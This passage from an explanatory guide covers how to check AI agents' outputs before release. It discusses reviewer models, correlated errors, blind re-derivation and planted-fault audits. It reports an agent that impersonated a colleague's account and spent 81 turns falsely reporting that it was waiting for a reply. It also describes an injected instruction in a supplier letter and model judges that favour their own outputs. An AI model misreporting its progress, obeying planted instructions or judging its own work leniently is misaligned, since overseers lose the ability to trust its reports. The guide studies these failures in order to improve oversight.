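More checks also refuse more good outputs. If each check wrongly refuses 5% of them, and all the errors are independent, the company can choose between these rules:

| Rule for release | Bad outputs released | Good outputs refused |
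|---|---|---|
| One check must approve | 30% | 5% |
| Two of three checks must approve | 21.6% | 0.7% |
| All three checks must approve | 2.7% | 14.3% |

A majority vote mostly reduces the number of good outputs that are refused. A company that mainly wants to stop bad outputs should require every check to approve, but then it has to handle the one in seven good outputs that the checks reject.

### The validation gap

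Some agents work through many steps and check each one before starting the next. Hu (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, proposes a system of this kind and points out that a step can pass its check and still be wrong. Hu calls this the validation gap. If *p* is the probability that a step which passed is truly correct, and the errors at different steps are independent, then

```
chance that every step is correct ≥ p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ
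```

If each of 20 steps is 98% likely to be correct, multiplying the probabilities gives 0.98 to the power 20, or about 67%. An agent that passes all 20 checks could therefore have a one-in-three chance of being wrong somewhere.

Hu describes 1 − *p* as the probability of a false positive, which is easy to confuse with the share of bad outputs that a check passes. The bound needs the share of passed outputs that are bad, which depends on the agent as well as the check. If an agent gets a step right 94% of the time, and a check passes every good output and a third of the bad ones, about 98% of the passed outputs are good.

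The independence assumption matters too. If each of the 20 steps goes wrong in a different 2% of runs, only 60% of runs are completely correct, compared with 98% if all the steps go wrong in the same 2%. Shared causes of error can therefore make a chain of steps more likely to be entirely correct. But they can make several checks of one output less effective, because one check is enough to stop a bad output and shared causes make all the checks miss it together.

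Hu distinguishes syntactic validation, which checks things like fields and formats, from semantic validation, which checks whether the content is right. Code can do syntactic validation almost perfectly, so *p* is close to 1, but that value covers only the output's form. Semantic validation is less reliable, especially when a language model does it.

To narrow the gap, Hu recommends using code to validate high-impact steps where possible and having a person review critical ones. Hu also expects later steps to fail when an earlier output is wrong. That often works for software, where a bad function crashes the program that calls it. It wouldn't work for a memo that wrongly recommends B, because the company can place a valid order with B. The paper is a design proposal and reports no experiments.

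### A second model as reviewer

A second model can judge whether the memo's reasons make sense, which ordinary code can't do. Models' measured performance as reviewers varies widely with the material.

Some of the best results come from *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tested 12 models on code that describes digital circuits. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro classified about 97% of the modules correctly. The models rarely accepted a faulty module, but they rejected 2% to 59% of the correct ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed no bugs and rejected 13% of the correct modules. If it did equally well on 1,000 memos, 20 of them bad, the manager would receive 147 warnings, of which 127 would be false. On a harder set of modules, the models' average accuracy fell from 86% to 67%.

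In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts and planted five errors in each. A single review found 20% to 40% of the errors on average, depending on the reviewing model and what it was given. Like people, the reviewing models were bad at noticing omissions. GPT-5.4 caught 58% of the factual errors but only 21% of the omissions, and Claude, reviewing in a new session, caught 48% and 19%.

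The two studies' results probably differ so much because a circuit module can be checked against a precise specification, while Song's reviewers had to find any kind of error in a whole document. Song's automatic scoring may also have misjudged some findings, since nobody checked it by hand. A carton memo falls in between, because its prices are easy to check but its reasons are not.

People and models also make different mistakes. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared them on Chinese financial documents with planted errors. People found 44% to 61% of the errors, depending on the type, and about 84% of their flags were correct. GPT-4o, now an old model, found 52% to 79%, but most of its flags were wrong. It may have had an advantage because it had written the errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers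 of scientific papers flagged largely different paragraphs. This suggests they could complement each other, although flags can be mistaken.

A model that flags too much can still be useful for screening. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), a study of errors in mathematical test problems, recommends starting with fixed checks that take little compute, then running a model that finds most of the errors but also flags many false ones. Experts would then review only what the model flagged. This saves the experts time, but they never see the errors the model missed.

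#### Preference for its own output

A model that reviews a memo it wrote may be too lenient. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote them. To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average, so anonymity doesn't solve the problem. Telling the models who had written each answer reduced the bias by only about 0.09 places.

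A release gate needs a yes-or-no verdict rather than a ranking. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested such verdicts on rules that code can check, such as "no commas". When an output broke a rule, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it if they had written it. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of programs, at 97%, but it was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. The ratio may be high partly because GPT-5 made very few mistakes about the other models' failures. The bias was weak or absent for several judges on some tests, and a vote among five model families reduced it but did not remove it.

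#### Errors that models share

Using a different company's model as the reviewer avoids most of this favouritism, but the two models may still make the same mistakes, and a reviewer that shares the writer's mistake will mark it as correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

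Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how much evidence a panel of models provides. If *n* judges have an average correlation *ρ* between their errors, the panel contains about as much information as this many independent judges:

```
n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)
```

The ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their correlation was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

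If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.6% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on almost 5% of cases, and the second judge catches fewer than half of the first one's mistakes.

The errors of large and small models overlapped much less, with a correlation of 0.07, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. On one of the two datasets, a panel of six large models plus the small ones was slightly less accurate than the three best models alone. On the other dataset it was more accurate, so a company can't assume that the most varied panel is the best.

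Building the reviewer differently doesn't guarantee independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper kind of judge. The language models repeated nearly all of the cheaper judge's confident errors, so using one kind to back up the other gained little.

Song's results show the same limits in document review. In one set of runs, Claude found 37% of the planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 43%. Together they found 57%, but they would have found 64% if their misses had been independent. Two Claude reviews found 43%. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found about 52%, which wasn't significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the mixed pair's gain over two Claude reviews may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. Song also couldn't verify the older Claude records, and mixed pairs from other combinations of runs scored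 lower, down to 45%.

A different model is still a sensible second reviewer if it is a good one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest reviewer in Song's study, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

### Checks that bring in new evidence

If a memo omits a charge, two reviewers who read only that memo can't find it, however different they are. The company can often gain more by changing what the reviewers look at than by choosing different reviewers.

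#### Deriving the answer again

In a blind re-derivation, a second agent receives the suppliers' forms and letters but not the memo, so the memo's arguments can't influence it. The second agent chooses a supplier and works out the total cost, and a program compares its answer with the memo's. If the memo recommends B for €2,280 and the second agent chooses A for €2,200, the manager sees both answers and the figures behind them.

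This is stricter than starting a new session and showing the model the finished draft. In Song's study, Claude did about equally well whether it reviewed its work in the original conversation or in a new one. Even having the reviewer answer the question first may not help much if it also reads the explanation, as in the earlier experiment with image questions.

Re-derivation fails if both agents follow the same bad source. An instruction in A's letter to ignore pallet charges could mislead the second agent as easily as the first. To avoid this, the company could use a program to extract the charges, or the manager could choose a supplier from the original offers before she opens the memo. Re-derivation is also better suited to tasks with one best answer. Two good reports of the same football match can differ in almost every sentence, so a difference between them isn't evidence of an error.

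#### Showing what the agent left out

An agent often already has evidence that it is wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. A language model annotated the runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

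An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The agent's screen had twice displayed evidence of the mistake, but a reviewer who read only its reports would have concluded that Alex was slow to answer.

Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that an independent judge read the evidence the agent didn't use. For the carton memo, a program could list every amount in the suppliers' letters that doesn't appear in the memo. The list would include the €150 pallet charge, even though nobody had written a rule about pallets. It would also include irrelevant amounts, such as the price of a different box, so it has to be short enough for the manager to read.

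#### Testing the output instead of reading it

A program can also test an output against something outside the text. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) checks translations of mathematical statements into a formal language. On one dataset, 8 of the 12 statements flagged by its numerical check had real defects. Across the datasets, a model that reviewed the meaning had missed many of the defects the numerical check found.

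*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) describes a program that checks an agent's computer commands before they run, partly by comparing them with the tools' help texts. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10% of the valid ones, always because of gaps in the help texts. The simplest tests, on syntax and on whether the tool exists, caught half of the errors with no false alarms. The program can't detect when a valid command is a bad idea, but the program's own mistakes have little to do with how convincing the agent sounds.

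### Planting the same faults before every check

The planted drafts that measure a reviewer's catch rate can also show how far the misses of different checks overlap, if the company puts the same drafts through each one. Suppose the manager and a second model each review 100 faulty memos separately, with these invented results:

| | Model catches | Model misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager catches | 55 | 5 | 60 |
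| Manager misses | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

If the manager's and the model's misses were independent, both would miss about 12 memos, but here they both miss 25. The model catches 70% of all the faults but only 15 (38%) of the 40 that the manager misses. A company that looked only at the 70% would overestimate how much the model adds to her review.

The company should repeat the test with other faulty memos and show her the model's verdict, because she may read less carefully when the model approves. The company should also include good memos to count wrong refusals.

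The results depend on who plants the faults. *FLAWS* (2025), which inserted errors into scientific papers, found that models had more trouble with errors written by GPT-5 than with those written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. People also tend to plant faults they have already thought of, so the true miss rate on unfamiliar faults is probably higher. The results may no longer hold once the company switches to a new model.

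### Auditing many outputs together

Sometimes no single memo is wrong, but the whole set favours one supplier. If an agent without a preference writes 100 memos about three equally good suppliers, it should recommend each about 33 times, with a standard deviation of √(100 × ⅓ × ⅔), or 4.7. If one supplier gets 45 recommendations, that is 2.5 standard deviations above the expected number. Chance alone would produce a count at least this high about 1% of the time for a supplier the company had picked in advance, and about 3% of the time for any of the three.

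The count is a reason to investigate and doesn't prove that anyone manipulated the agent. Several other things could explain it, and the company can test most of them by running the agent again on the same offers:

| Possible explanation | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The agent tends to choose the first supplier on the list | Shuffle the list and see whether the preference follows the position |
| The model favours a familiar name | Swap the suppliers' names and see whether the preference follows the name |
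| A's letter contains an instruction or persuasive wording | Remove the letters and see whether the preference disappears |
| A's offers were actually better | Have a buyer compare the offers without seeing the recommendations |
| The manager refused memos that recommended B or C | Count all the drafts, not just the published memos |

The calculation also assumes that the 100 decisions are independent. If the suppliers made the same offers for ten weeks in a row, the agent may have repeated one choice ten times. Counting several judges' votes on the same memo causes a similar problem. Hossain and colleagues found that treating every judge's vote as separate evidence produced a significant difference in up to 28% of comparisons where a test that counted each example once found none.

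Small preferences are hard to detect. An agent that chooses A 40% of the time would recommend it in about 40 of 100 memos, which is well within the range of chance. The company would need about 300 memos before such a preference typically stood out as clearly as the 45 did. At one memo a week, that would take almost six years, so running the agent on several hundred invented offers is more practical.

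### Which outputs deserve which checks

Every check adds expense or delay, so not every output should get all of them. Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts an agent's actions into three tiers by their impact and how easily someone can reverse them. The agent takes some actions alone, notifies a person about others, and needs approval for the rest. An automated check filters out forbidden actions before a person sees them.

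A company could apply the same idea to outputs:

| Output | If it is wrong | Suitable checks |
|---|---|---|
| Internal meeting summary | A colleague corrects it | Contract, occasional audit |
| Reply to a customer | The company can apologise but can't unsend it | Contract, second model, a person for sensitive cases |
| Weekly carton order | The company overpays or runs out of cartons | Contract, blind re-derivation, manager's approval |
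| Payment to a new bank account | The money may be gone | Contract, call to a known number, two approvals |

A rough calculation can show whether an extra check is worthwhile. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 orders leave out a charge, and the existing checks let 18% of them through, or 3.6 orders. A new check that catches half of those stops 1.8. At €4 of someone's time per order, the check costs €4,000, so it is worthwhile only if a bad order does more than about €2,200 of damage. An €80 overpayment doesn't justify that, but a packing line stopped for lack of cartons might. An automatic re-derivation that catches as many errors for 10 cents per order is worthwhile if the damage exceeds €56. Both thresholds rise if the checks also refuse correct orders.

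The company can also get more from the same reviewing time. Microsoft's *Only believe what you can validate* (2026) describes experts who received a 2,500-word document from an agent, skimmed the first lines and said it looked good. It recommends asking them to confirm or correct each business rule the agent extracted. The company then has a decision on each rule instead of a general impression. The experts still need a separate check for rules the agent left out.

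Delaying a release helps only if new evidence can arrive in the meantime. If the company holds Monday's order until Tuesday, it may learn that A has raised its price, but it may also miss B's noon deadline. If A allows free cancellation for a day, the company can place the order on Monday and finish the slower checks before the cancellation period ends.

Before a company switches to a new system, it can run that system alongside the old one without acting on the new system's outputs. Microsoft lists this as the most demanding check on new software because it compares the two systems on real work. The comparison can show where the systems disagree but not which one is right, and it can miss errors they share.

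In a staged release, a company sends an output to a small group first. Suppose an agent writes a message to 10,000 customers and one recipient in 100 would complain about an error in it. If the company sends it to 50 people first, it has about a 39% chance of receiving at least one complaint. With 300 people, the chance is 95%. Staged release works for faults that recipients notice and report quickly, such as a broken link. If the message leaves out a fee, customers may not find out until the bill arrives, by which time the company will have sent the message to everyone.
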